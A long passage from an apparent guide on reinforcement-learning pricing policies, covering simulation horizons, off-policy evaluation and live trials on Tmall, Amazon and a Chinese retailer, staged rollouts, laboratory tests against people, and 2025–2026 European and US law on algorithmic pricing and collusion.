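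In the price-cut example, retaliation makes the cut unprofitable only if the effective horizon exceeds about 14 periods. With a δ of 0.01, a horizon that long is outside the safe range. The guarantee covers the worst possible market, so a horizon outside that range may still work, but the builder has to test it.

The builder can start by measuring how long rivals take to react and choosing a horizon several times longer, then retrain the policy with a shorter and a longer horizon. If the learned prices change sharply, the result depends heavily on the horizon, and the policy needs more tests against rivals that retaliate.

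Zhu and Chang gave Hotel A's learner a longer horizon by having it count five days of actual revenue before relying on its own estimate. Revenue looked good, but prices still hardly responded to demand or remaining rooms.

### Years of training in a few hours

A million price changes at five-minute intervals take about nine and a half years. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed 850,000 periods, which would take about eight years at the same pace. Each of Amma's training sessions covers two simulated years, so 400 sessions cover 800 years of trading. Zhu and Chang's final policy trained on 2,000 booking seasons of 30 days each, or 164 years.

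Long simulations do no harm if the shop trains a policy in the simulator and then stops it learning. But if the policy or its simulated rivals keep learning during the test, their final prices may describe a market that real sellers would take eight years to reach, if nothing else changed. A shop that changes its price every five minutes makes about 26,000 changes in a quarter, only 3% of the 850,000 simulated.

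If a policy loses money for the first two simulated years and earns it back later, its average profit over the whole run is no use to a shop that will judge it after three months. A plot of simulated profit against calendar time shows these early losses. The builder should score the policy over the period in which the shop would use it, and let simulated rivals learn only as much as real ones could in that time.

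### When rivals and demand change after training

A pricing policy may stop working within months because costs, tastes or competitors have changed. Competitors may also change in response to the policy itself, for example by buying faster software after months of lost sales. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that rules based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to them.

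Frequent updates are a partial remedy. *Dealing with the Dimensionality Curse in Dynamic Pricing Competition* compares sellers in a market where rivals' prices change at random, independently of the seller's. When those prices were falling and changed often, a seller that updated its own price frequently without knowing any future prices earned 98% of the maximum, while one that knew all future prices but could update only occasionally earned 69%. When prices were rising, the seller that knew the future did slightly better, earning 95% against 93%. The best single fixed price, chosen with full knowledge of the future, earned only 35% to 84%. But updating helps only if the policy's model of customers is still accurate; if customers have become more price-sensitive, frequent updates will repeat the same mistake more often.

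Retraining updates that picture. Rawat describes a Chinese hotel chain whose software revised its estimates every day using bookings for the night before. The estimates could follow changing demand, but the software was no longer mathematically guaranteed to settle on the best policy. A shop can detect drift by comparing sales with the forecast each week and with the same month a year earlier. Profit alone is a poor signal because it also depends on visitor numbers, which is one reason Alibaba's Tmall marketplace used revenue per visitor as its reward.

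Retraining on the shop's own records can also preserve an old mistake. Baek and colleagues study sellers that re-estimate demand after every period but leave out rivals' prices. Suppose the sellers all begin with very small price tests around the same average. Baek and colleagues prove that, in the long run, prices stay at that average if it lies between the Nash and monopoly prices, and move to the monopoly price if it lies below the Nash price or above the monopoly price. More data doesn't correct the estimates, because the sellers' prices keep moving together and each seller mistakes its rivals' effect on sales for its own.

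Continued price tests can break this pattern, as they do in Light and Wang's model, but only if they are independent of rivals' tests. A shop that retrains should therefore keep some price changes of random timing and size in its records and include rivals' prices in the demand model wherever it can observe them.

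## Taking a policy from simulation to live prices

Even a shop with a good simulator doesn't know what a policy will earn from real customers. It can find out gradually, first by checking the policy against the shop's sales records, then by letting it price a few products while managers price the rest. In two field tests of this approach, one on Alibaba's Tmall marketplace and one at another Chinese online retailer, the new policy did better than the managers' pricing, though neither test measured how competitors reacted.

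### Learning from managers' past prices

*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how an Alibaba team let learned policies set live prices on Tmall from July 2018. The team had no usable simulator of Tmall, whereas a program that plays board games can practise in an exact copy of the game. Even a slightly wrong live price could quickly lose a lot of money.

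The team therefore trained its programs on prices that managers had already set. Each record contained a product's situation on one day, its price, the reward that followed, and its situation the next day. The situation included coupons, recent sales, the numbers of visitors and buyers, customer comments, and the state of similar products.

DQN and DDPG learned from these records before setting any live prices. DQN chose from a fixed number of price bands, while DDPG could choose an exact price. Neither could price a product below its lowest or above its highest recent price. After talking to pricing managers, the team chose to change prices daily, because more frequent changes could damage customers' trust.

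This gives a program a sensible starting point and keeps it close to prices the shop has tried.

### Why revenue was a poor reward

Revenue depends heavily on how many people visit. Suppose a product has 1,000 visitors on Monday at a price of 50 and brings in 2,000 in revenue. On Tuesday the site runs a promotion, 3,000 people visit, and the product brings in 4,500 at a price of 60. If the program's reward were revenue, the higher price would get the larger reward, even though revenue per visitor fell from 2.00 to 1.50. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each day's revenue by the number of unique visitors.

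This worked for luxury goods, which sell rarely. Across 2,000 of them, revenue per visitor tended to rise when prices fell, with a correlation of −0.57 over 90 days. For 4,000 everyday products the correlation was only 0.15, and revenue per visitor rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with price. The team worried that the program would never settle on a policy, so for these products it switched to the change in revenue per visitor:

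reward = revenue per visitor today − revenue per visitor τ days earlier.

If τ is 1, this change to the reward doesn't affect which policy is best in the long run. With a discount factor of γ, the discounted total of all future changes equals (1 − γ) times the discounted total of revenue per visitor, minus yesterday's figure. Yesterday's figure is already fixed, so the same policy maximises both totals. The benefit must come from easier learning, probably because subtracting yesterday's figure removes large differences between products that have nothing to do with today's price.

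Both rewards ignore costs and any extra visitors that a price attracts. If a price cut raises the number of visitors from 1,000 to 1,500 and lowers revenue per visitor from 2.00 to 1.80, revenue grows from 2,000 to 2,700 but the reward falls. This makes the choice of reward risky for a shop whose prices affect its search ranking or advertising clicks.

### Testing a policy on sales records

Before going live, Liu and colleagues trained and tested their policies on about 2.4 million records, covering more than 40,000 everyday products over 60 days. They trained the policies on the first 59 days and tested them on the last. For each record from the last day, they compared the policy's price with the manager's. If the two were close, they counted the reward that the manager's price had earned. Otherwise, they discarded the record. The policy's score was the average of the counted rewards.

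On this test, training on the change in revenue per visitor gave better and steadier results than training on revenue per visitor itself. DQN did best with 100 price bands, out of five options from 10 to 200. DDPG overtook DQN once it had trained on enough records.

The test's main weakness is that managers don't set prices at random. In this invented example, a manager charged either 10 or 12 over 100 days, half of them busy, with the same number of visitors each day:

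| | Revenue per visitor at 10 | Revenue per visitor at 12 | Days the manager charged 10 | Days the manager charged 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy days | 4.00 | 3.60 | 5 | 45 |
| Quiet days | 2.00 | 1.60 | 45 | 5 |

A policy that always charges 10 would earn 3.00 per visitor, and one that always charges 12 would earn 2.60. But the test scores the first policy at 2.20, because most of its matching days were quiet, and the second at 3.40, which wrongly puts the second well ahead.

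The usual correction gives more weight to days when the manager chose a price that was rare for the situation. The manager charged 10 on one busy day in ten, so each of those five days counts ten times, while each quiet day at 10 counts 1.11 times. This gives the first policy the correct score of 3.00. The correction also makes the estimate noisier, because five days now make up half of it.

It also works only if the shop's records include whatever the manager was reacting to when setting prices. Rawat lists this kind of assumption among the conditions for treating such a comparison as evidence of cause and effect. A shop that sets some prices at random, and records the probability of each, doesn't have to guess what influenced its managers' choices.

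The test also provides little evidence about long-run profit. If a policy and the managers agree on one day in five, they will agree 14 days in a row about once in six billion tries. Liu and colleagues scored single days, but trained their policies with a discount factor as high as 0.99, which gives substantial weight to rewards months away. The records also show only how competitors reacted to the managers. A test on past sales can therefore identify a plainly bad policy, but a good score is weak evidence that the policy will make money.

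### Luxury goods in a Tmall sale

Liu and colleagues write that they couldn't show different customers different prices at the same time because it was illegal. Instead, they compared the products the policy priced with others of the same brand and category that had sold similarly.

In the first live test, DQN priced 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten of each in stock. It chose one of nine discounts, from 10% to 90%, and its reward was profit per visitor. Managers priced 2,000 matched products. Both groups kept their normal prices for 15 days, followed by a 15-day sale. The published figures are rescaled so that the managers' group has a revenue per visitor of 1 and a profit per visitor of −1 on the first day of the sale:

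| | DQN | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor, normal prices | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue per visitor, sale | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit per visitor, normal prices | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Profit per visitor, sale | 0.16 | −0.04 |

The two groups had performed similarly before the sale, which makes the comparison more convincing. During the sale, DQN's products earned 38% more revenue per visitor and made a profit, while the managers priced below cost and lost money.

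Much of that loss came on the managers' first day. If −0.04 is a simple average over the 15 days, their other 14 days made an average profit of about 0.03. That is still well below DQN's 0.16, but one sale with such a disastrous first day is weak evidence of how the next would go. On the eleventh day, DQN also priced below cost, and both revenue and profit per visitor then rose. Liu and colleagues credit the price cut, but a single episode can't rule out coincidence. They don't report how much stock each group had left at the end.

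### Everyday goods on Tmall

For the second test, the team chose 1,000 everyday products from 200 categories and matched them with 3,000 that managers continued to price. The managers usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue disappointed them. To allow for seasons and annual promotions, the score compared revenue per visitor with the same day a year earlier:

| 30-day period | Managers' 3,000 products | The 1,000 test products |
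|---|---|---|
| Same pricing for both groups | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| First test | 1.00 | 5.10 (DQN) |
| Second test | 1.00 | 5.03 (DQN), 6.07 (DDPG) |

The scores in this table are rescaled changes from the previous year, so a score of 5.10 doesn't mean a fivefold increase in revenue. Suppose revenue per visitor was 2.00 a year earlier in both groups. If it rose by 0.02 for the managers' products, a score of 5.10 means it rose by 0.10 for DQN's, which would now be earning 4% more than the managers'. If it rose by 0.20 for the managers' products, DQN's would be earning 37% more. Liu and colleagues don't publish the original figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. They also give no margins of error. Because the score measures revenue, it could improve while profit fell.

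Matching can also exaggerate a gain. Two shampoos of the same brand compete with each other, so if the policy cuts the price of one, some of its new customers would otherwise have bought the other, which the managers price. The comparison counts those customers twice, as a gain for the policy and a loss for the managers. The law may have kept the team from randomising customers, but the team could still have chosen the policy's products at random. In the second test it did randomly split its own products between DQN and DDPG, so the comparison between those two programs is the most reliable in the experiment.

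Liu and colleagues didn't measure rivals' reactions in either test, so the results don't show whether other sellers matched the new prices, ignored them or never noticed them.

### Five weeks at a Chinese retailer

In their baby bottle study, Fisher and colleagues estimated how customers respond to prices and compare shops, then built a pricing policy. Every day, the policy calculated its best response to competitors' prices and stock. It maximised total revenue from all 15 bottles, subject to the retailer's minimum average margin, a range for each product's margin, and limits on each price, including any that manufacturers imposed.

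The policy used estimates of how closely customers compare the same bottle across shops. When competitors changed a price by ¥10, the policy changed its own by ¥4 to ¥6. Without those estimates, it would have changed its price by only about ¥1.

The live test avoided the problem of substitution between similar products. Nine of the bottles were for babies up to six months old and six were for older babies, and parents rarely substitute one for the other. In one region of China, the policy priced the first group for a week, then the second group, then both. Two other regions, 800 to 1,000 miles away with their own warehouses, kept their usual pricing. Managers there didn't know about the test. Managers in the test region heard that it was another experiment with random prices, so that they wouldn't change how they priced the remaining bottles.

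The researchers needed the other regions because demand for the two groups was already moving in different directions. Suppose in one week revenue from the first group rises by 15% in the test region and 3% elsewhere, while revenue from the second group rises by 1% everywhere. The estimated effect of the policy is the 12-point gap between regions in the first group minus the zero gap in the second, or 12 percentage points.

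Revenue rose by between 10.9% and 12.4%, depending on what else the calculation took into account. Gross margin stayed about the same as a percentage of sales, so gross profit should have grown by about as much. Before the live test, the researchers had calculated that the policy would have earned 7% more revenue on past data. The live gain was larger, but the two figures cover different periods, so comparing them is only a rough test of the prediction's accuracy.

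The policy responds to competitors' current prices but doesn't account for how they might respond to its own. The test was probably too short to show how much this reduces earnings. The policy priced each group for two weeks, and the slowest competitor would leave a given bottle's price unchanged for that long about three times in four. If competitors later adopted similar software, prices would tend towards the Nash price. An 11% gain over five weeks is good evidence that the policy suited customer demand better than the old pricing did, but it doesn't establish what the policy would earn over a year.

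### Launching in stages

A shop can combine the useful parts of both tests in a launch like this one. The numbers are examples, and the shop should set its own before the launch.

| Stage | Who sets the live prices | Reasons to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Managers | The policy scores below the managers, or few records resemble its choices |
| Silent run, two weeks | Managers, while the software records what the policy would have charged | The policy keeps hitting its price limits or reacts to faulty data |
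| Small launch, eight weeks | The policy for 50 products, managers for 150 similar ones | Losses pass a limit set in advance |
| Wider launch | The policy for most products | The gain shrinks as competitors respond |
| Normal running | The policy for about 90% of products | Profit falls in both groups, or new price tests contradict the demand model |

**Price limits.** The floor should cover every cost that rises with sales:

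floor = unit cost / (1 − fee rate − minimum margin).

With a unit cost of 10, a marketplace fee of 15% and a minimum margin of 5%, the price floor is 12.50. A simple ceiling is the product's highest recent price, as on Tmall. Limiting how far a price can move in one day gives people time to notice a mistake. These limits can rule out a useful price war. On Tmall, a floor at cost would have blocked the below-cost prices that Liu and colleagues credit with a later recovery. For a new policy, though, the profit missed because of a limit is usually smaller than the loss possible without one.

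**Number of products.** Starting with few products limits the shop's potential losses but makes the results noisy. Suppose the change in a product's weekly profit typically varies by 30% for reasons unrelated to the policy. A test comparing 50 products with 150 others can reliably detect only a difference of about 14% or more in the first week, and needs about eight weeks to detect a difference of 5%. With the 1,000 and 3,000 products of the second Tmall test, a week would be enough to detect a difference of 3%. These figures assume that products vary independently. When a holiday or a competitor's sale affects many of them at once, the test has to run longer.

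The shop should draw the test products at random from groups that don't compete with one another, and permanently keep some products on the old pricing as a comparison group. Even a good comparison can miss the effect of a price war. If a competitor responds to the policy by cutting prices across its whole range, the shop's profit might fall from 100 to 90 on the policy's products and from 100 to 88 on the others. The policy would then appear to have gained 2, even though the shop had lost more than a tenth of its profit. The shop therefore also has to monitor its total profit and competitors' prices.

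**Drift.** Fisher and colleagues advise retailers to repeat their price tests periodically, because products and competitors come and go. If customers no longer respond as the demand model predicts, the retailer should re-estimate the model before it retrains the policy.

**Switching off.** Some problems should stop the policy at once, such as a price outside the limits, a missing cost or competitor data that has stopped updating. The check for these problems should run in separate software, so that one fault can't disable both the policy and the check. Poor sales should stop the policy only after enough evidence has built up. If a shop checks results every day with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days. A daily rate of 0.1% reduces that chance to 3%. The shop can also cap total losses in case waiting for certainty would lose too much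 money.

The shop also needs to decide what replaces the policy. A list of prices that managers have approved and keep up to date is safer than freezing the policy's last prices, which would preserve whatever went wrong.

### European competition law

A policy can pass all these checks and still create legal trouble. European law treats agreements between competitors separately from abuse of a dominant position, and in 2026 the European Commission issued new guidelines only on abuse. According to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), the Commission adopted them on 3 September and withdrew its 2009 guidance. The guidelines cover conduct that excludes competitors. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) notes that they bind only the Commission, though national courts may follow them.

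Most shops are too small to be dominant alone. In the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes dominance as generally unlikely below a 40% market share, with exceptions. But several firms can be dominant together, even without an agreement, if they coordinate simply by watching and responding to one another. The Commission has rarely brought such cases and expects that algorithms may lead to more of them. It looks at four factors:

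- whether the firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, which software from a platform or another third party may make easier even for dissimilar firms
- whether they can see when one of them departs from it, which AI may also make easier
- whether a credible deterrent keeps each of them from departing
- whether competitors and customers are too weak to undo the result.

A deviation test is directly relevant to the third factor. The Commission doesn't need proof that anyone threatened or carried out a punishment. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough to deter sellers, as it can be in the two-seller market. High prices without any threat, such as those a no-regret learner can produce, fit this factor much less well.

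Joint dominance isn't illegal in itself. The Commission must also show an abuse, which under these guidelines means conduct capable of excluding competitors, so high prices alone wouldn't be enough. It generally doesn't have to show that the firms intended to distort competition, so "the software learned it by itself" is a weak defence for a policy that drives a smaller seller out of the market. A builder who finds that a policy punishes undercutting should raise it with a lawyer before launch, and keep the training settings and test results.

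### Shared pricing software in the United States

American law forbids agreements to fix prices, and the recent disputes mostly concern software that several competitors share. In the best-known case, federal and state authorities accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of helping competing landlords keep rents high. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports that RealPage entered a consent decree to resolve the federal investigation. The settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competing landlords' private data to set current rents, and would require any private data used to train it to be at least a year old.

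Other cases continue. A group of states argue that the federal settlement doesn't end their own lawsuit, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. One landlord in that lawsuit agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the trial in a separate District of Columbia case will no longer start on 29 March 2027.

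California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. A policy that one shop builds and uses alone doesn't meet the definition, but a repricer with many customers may well meet it. Even then, using the repricer is unlawful only if there is also an agreement or coercion.

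New York's law on shared algorithms covers only housing. It took effect on 15 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025). According to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, the law bars third parties from operating or licensing an algorithm that coordinates competing landlords. It also forbids landlords from setting rents based on such an algorithm's recommendations.

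RealPage challenged the law, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the provision on landlords. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution partly protects, and called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The ruling is preliminary, so firms that sell pricing recommendations can't rely on it as permission.

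Training a policy on a shop's own sales and competitors' public prices is very different from the conduct alleged against RealPage. Using a repricer that pools private sales data from competing shops is much closer to it, so a shop should ask its supplier whose data the software uses before buying.

### Customers' personal data

New York also regulates prices based on personal data. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their data to set a price, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports that the law survived a challenge by the National Retail Federation in federal district court. The federation appealed and filed its *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) in January.

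In June 2026 the state legislature passed a stricter bill, the One Fair Price Act, which would ban such prices outright. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), businesses could still use dynamic pricing, with a disclosure, as long as the algorithm doesn't use personal data to set prices. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, which would take effect 180 days after she signs it. Clark Hill calculated that this would be May 2027 at the earliest if she signed after the November election. New York City's council has approved its own ban, as Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports.

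These rules affect how a shop can test its prices. Changing a product's price for everyone at random times uses no personal data. The state bill counts purchase history, browsing history and real-time location as personal data. A shop that wants to compare regions, as Fisher and colleagues did, should therefore first check whether the way it assigns customers to regions counts as using their location.

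## Controlled trials against real competitors

The live tests on Tmall and at the Chinese retailer did not measure how competitors reacted. Measuring this requires a trial in which the researchers know one seller's policy exactly and can watch what its rivals do. Few researchers have run such a trial, either on a live marketplace or in a laboratory where people set prices for money.

### Two seller accounts on a live marketplace

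Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes a trial he ran on an online marketplace with Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and Maximilian Schaefer. Their draft paper, "Algorithms in the Wild", is dated December 2023 and appears to have no later version. The four opened two seller accounts, stocked both with the same cheap product and made real sales. They then tested one account's policy against the other's, while their own software recorded every seller's price each minute.

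The marketplace shows each visitor one featured seller's price, with a prominent link to buy from that seller. The other offers are behind a link that is easy to miss. A seller that was even slightly cheaper than the next cheapest almost always got the featured position, and two sellers at the same price each got it about half the time.

Both accounts had to set prices between 2.00, which represented the unit cost, and 2.65. The researchers chose this range to undercut the marketplace's other sellers, so that the two accounts would compete only with each other. A price usually stayed in effect for five or ten minutes, and both sellers' new prices normally appeared at the same time. Each match lasted about a day and a half.

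### Beating a rule that always undercuts

The first policy was a simple rule that many commercial repricers offer: charge slightly less than the cheapest rival, but never less than the floor. Because the rule responds to the rival's last price, a rival that knows the rule can stay ahead of it. Suppose the rule undercuts by two cents and the rival now charges 2.50. The rule will charge 2.48 at the next update, so the rival moves to 2.47 at that same update. The rule then goes to 2.45 and the rival to 2.44. (The draft describes a cut of one cent, but two cents fits its results better.)

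The rival keeps the featured position as prices fall. At the floor, it jumps back to 2.65 and loses the position for one update, because the rule is still undercutting its old price. The rule then raises its price too, and prices start falling again. Bramante and his co-authors call this policy "relentless cycling". *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes commercial repricers with similar "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise prices to try to get competitors to follow.

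A full cycle takes 23 updates, and the cycling policy loses the featured position in only one of them, so in theory it should hold the position about 95.5% of the time. In the live market the figure was 86.5%, mainly because of the marketplace's interface for changing prices. Updates came at irregular intervals, and sometimes one seller's new price appeared before the other's, which let the rule undercut successfully. Another seller also dropped its price to 2.50, so the rule sometimes restarted from 2.48 instead of following the jump to 2.65. The researchers left those episodes out of the calculation.

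The cycling policy lost nine percentage points, mostly because of timing, even though it could predict its rival's every move. A simulator in which both sellers always update at the same time would not have shown that loss. Builders can avoid this mistake by recording how long real price changes take to appear and drawing the simulated delays from those records.

### EXP3 step by step

The researchers' own learning policy was EXP3, the no-regret program that den Boer and colleagues tested against Q-learning. It doesn't need to know the rival's rule or what its other choices would have earned. In this trial it had five possible moves: set a price 4 or 2 cents below the lowest current price, match that price, or go 2 or 4 cents above it. Each move has a weight, and all the weights start at 1. At every update, EXP3 does the following:

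1. It turns the weights into probabilities. The probability of a move is 0.9 times its share of the total weight, plus 0.02. The 0.02 ensures that EXP3 keeps trying every move occasionally.
2. It draws a move at random using these probabilities and sets the price.
3. It observes the reward, which is its price if it then holds the featured position and zero otherwise.
4. It multiplies the weight of the move it made by exp[0.1 × reward / (5 × probability of that move)]. The other weights stay the same.

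At the first update, each move has a probability of 0.20. If EXP3 draws the 4-cent cut, charges 2.50 and gets the featured position, the exponent is 0.1 × 2.50 / (5 × 0.20) = 0.25. That move's weight rises from 1 to 1.28, and its probability from 20% to 24%. Dividing by the probability compensates for how seldom EXP3 tries some moves, so a good move with a low weight can still catch up. When the price reaches the floor, a separate rule resets it to 2.65, because none of the five moves could do that.

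Anyone who copies this design should change the reward, which ignores costs. A featured price of 2.60 earns only 27% more reward than one of 2.04, but if each unit costs 2.00, it earns fifteen times as much profit per sale. EXP3 was therefore learning mainly to be featured often. Standard EXP3 also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so prices above 2 make its weights jump more sharply than its designers intended.

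### The commercial repricer's results

The only outside competitor in the trial was a commercial repricer that its supplier advertises as using artificial intelligence. The researchers chose its profit-maximising setting. The supplier doesn't disclose how the software works.

| Policy | Rival | Time in the featured position | How it priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relentless cycling | Undercutting rule | About 86.5% | Stayed just below the rule's next price |
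| Commercial repricer | Undercutting rule | Below 50% throughout | Sometimes held or raised its price |
| EXP3 | Undercutting rule | Above 50% and rising | Learned to cut by 4 cents most of the time |
| EXP3 | Commercial repricer | Above 50% and rising | Mixed its moves, leaning towards a 2-cent cut by the end |

EXP3 learned within a day and a half, which allows at most about 430 updates at five-minute intervals, far fewer than Q-learners usually need. Against the undercutting rule, a 4-cent cut won outright, while a 2-cent cut only tied with the rule's next price. Because the tie earned a reward about half the time, EXP3 never dropped the 2-cent cut completely.

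These results are a poor measure of the commercial repricer's skill. The researchers asked it to maximise profit but scored it on time in the featured position. If each unit cost 2.00, a seller featured 40% of the time at an average price of 2.40 would make more than twice as much profit as a rival featured the other 60% of the time at 2.10. The draft doesn't report either seller's profit. Each price cycle between the repricer and the rule lasted about 500 minutes, so the match included only about four cycles, and the repricer may have needed longer to learn. The researchers also suggest that the repricer could have been waiting for its rival to run out of stock, though they think a lack of sophistication is more likely.

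The trial also covers only one product and one repricer, with a single match for each pairing. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) documents repricers ranging from fixed rules to self-learning software, so another supplier's repricer could do much better or worse. The trial does show that a program that starts with no knowledge of its rival can find a good response in a live market within two days, if it has few choices and gets feedback within minutes.

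None of the researchers' own live policies weighed present profit against future profit, and the supplier doesn't reveal whether its repricer did, so we can't tell from the trial whether commercial repricers learn to collude. Even relentless cycling is short-sighted, because it always lowers the price to 2.00 before jumping back up. Jumping sooner means more updates without the featured position but a higher average price in the rest. In a simulation, Bramante and his co-authors had a Q-learner choose when to jump. It settled on the best point after about 5,000 periods, or 17 days at five minutes each, and earned more than plain cycling even while learning.

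That learner was tested under favourable conditions. Its table started with the value of the best policy, its price cuts were always large enough to beat the rule, and the rule never changed. The draft gives 2.35 as the best price from which to jump, which maximises revenue with the simulation's 2-cent steps. If each unit costs 2.00, the same calculation gives about 2.51. The researchers say they still have to test the forward-looking learner in a real market.

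### Used books on Amazon

*Dealing with the Dimensionality Curse in Dynamic Pricing Competition* describes a larger trial on Amazon's German marketplace, in which Schlosser and Boissier worked with one of the ten biggest sellers of used books there. The seller had more than ten years' experience in the market and over 100,000 titles, with 1 to 20 copies of each. It set prices using rules it had adjusted as it learned from its sales on Amazon.

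The policy treats competitors' prices as fixed and recalculates at every update. A statistical model predicted whether a book would sell from 30 features of the offer, such as its price rank, the number of competitors, and the sellers' ratings. The model used about 20 million recorded market situations a month, with an average of seven competitors in each. The seller also set some prices at random to make the estimates less biased.

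The shop can't reorder a particular used book, so selling a copy today means it can't sell that copy later. The policy therefore compares the profit from a sale with the value of keeping the copy. Suppose keeping it is worth €2.00. A price that leaves a profit of €3 and has a 10% chance of selling has an expected gain of 0.10 × (3 − 2) = €0.10. A higher price that leaves €5 and has a 5% chance has an expected gain of 0.05 × (5 − 2) = €0.15, so the policy picks the higher price. A lower discount factor reduces the value of keeping the copy. If that value falls to €0.50, the expected gains become €0.25 and €0.225, and the policy picks the lower price.

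Schlosser and Boissier used four discount factors to create four versions of their pricing policy, from patient to aggressive. They randomly assigned about 3,300 books to each version and to the seller's own rules, and compared the five groups for two months. They updated prices equally often in all five groups, which mattered because reaction speed alone could raise or lower profit by more than 20% in the paper's simulations.

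| Pricing | Share sold | Revenue per sale | Profit per sale | Profit per book in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's rules | 36.3% | €6.71 | €1.90 | €0.69 |
| Version 1 (most patient) | 23.2% | €8.19 | €3.07 | €0.71 |
| Version 2 | 31.6% | €7.56 | €2.57 | €0.81 |
| Version 3 | 35.4% | €7.37 | €2.42 | €0.86 |
| Version 4 (most aggressive) | 37.3% | €7.00 | €2.13 | €0.79 |

Version 3 made 24% more profit than the seller's rules while selling almost as many books. That is the best of four results, so it probably includes some luck. The average gain across all four versions, 15%, is a more cautious estimate. The paper also notes that version 4 sold books faster and more profitably than the rules, but with groups of this size the one-point difference in books sold could easily be chance. The paper doesn't give margins of error for profit.

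The table leaves out the value of unsold books, which puts the patient version at a disadvantage. If every leftover book eventually brought in another €1, version 1 would almost catch up with version 3. Revenue would have been a misleading score here too, because version 2 brought in about 2% less revenue per book than the seller's rules, but 17% more profit.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the matched products on Tmall. Competitors also had two months to respond, so the result already includes the effect of any changes they made to the prices of these books. The paper doesn't report their reactions separately, so we can't tell whether they ignored the new prices or whether the policy earned more despite being undercut. The simulations predicted that a policy that ignores reactions would lose little, and the Amazon result is consistent with that for a market with many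 sellers, where one shop's price rarely changes what the others do. It is weaker evidence that a shop with a single close competitor can ignore reactions.

### A trained policy meets people

Laboratory markets are less realistic than real ones, but researchers know the benchmark prices against which to judge the results. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a market with two or three sellers of an identical product and no costs. Each round, the sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is no more than 4, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner uses 1 as the Nash price. After every round, the game has a 95% chance of continuing, which gives people the same reason to consider the future as a discount factor of 0.95 gives a program.

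Werner first trained Q-learners against one another, with 10,000 combinations of settings and 1,000 runs of each. He then had to pick one policy to play against people. His score was

average estimated long-run profit over all situations × share of situations in which the policy's price is a best reply to its training partner.

A policy with an average of 2,000 that replies correctly in only half of all situations scores 1,000. Averaging over all situations matters because people may put the policy in situations that its training partner never did. In two-seller markets, the 100 highest-scoring policies all used the same rule, known as win-stay lose-shift. They charge 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and charge 1 otherwise. A seller that undercuts therefore faces a price of 1 in the next round, and if it also charges 1 in that round, both go back to 4.

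With three sellers, more than half of the 100 best policies had longer punishments, and most of those were unique to one set of training partners. Werner saw this as the over-specialisation that Eschenbaum and colleagues had found. He chose a version of win-stay lose-shift for the three-seller markets too.

In 2021, 313 people took part in the experiment online and were paid according to their profits. The policy had stopped learning. Participants knew which sellers used an algorithm but not how it worked. Each person played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

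| Market | Average market price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Two algorithms (simulated) | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| Three people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| Three algorithms (simulated) | 2.26 | 0.42 |

In self-play, two pricing algorithms charged almost the full monopoly price. When a person replaced one of them, the price fell to about the level that two people reached. In markets with three sellers, prices were lower when one seller was an algorithm than when all three were people, but the difference was only weakly significant.

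People also improved with practice. Pairs charged 2.14 in the first game and 2.84 in the last, and groups of three went from 1.57 to 2.40, which matches what three algorithms charged in simulation. A test against beginners would therefore have exaggerated the algorithms' advantage. Similarly, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the Q-learners tended to cooperate less.

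Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, an earlier draft of the paper, shows how a person can exploit two copies of the algorithm. After everyone charges 1, both algorithms return to 4. The person then charges 3, wins all 60 customers and earns 180. In the next round all three charge 1, the person earns 20, and the cycle repeats. This averages 100 per round, compared with 80 for sharing the monopoly price. Against only one algorithm, the same strategy averages 105, less than the 120 from sharing. Prices in the experiment did spike every other round in the later games, in both kinds of market. The Q-learners never found this strategy while training together, but calculating the best reply to their frozen policies would have revealed it before any person found it.

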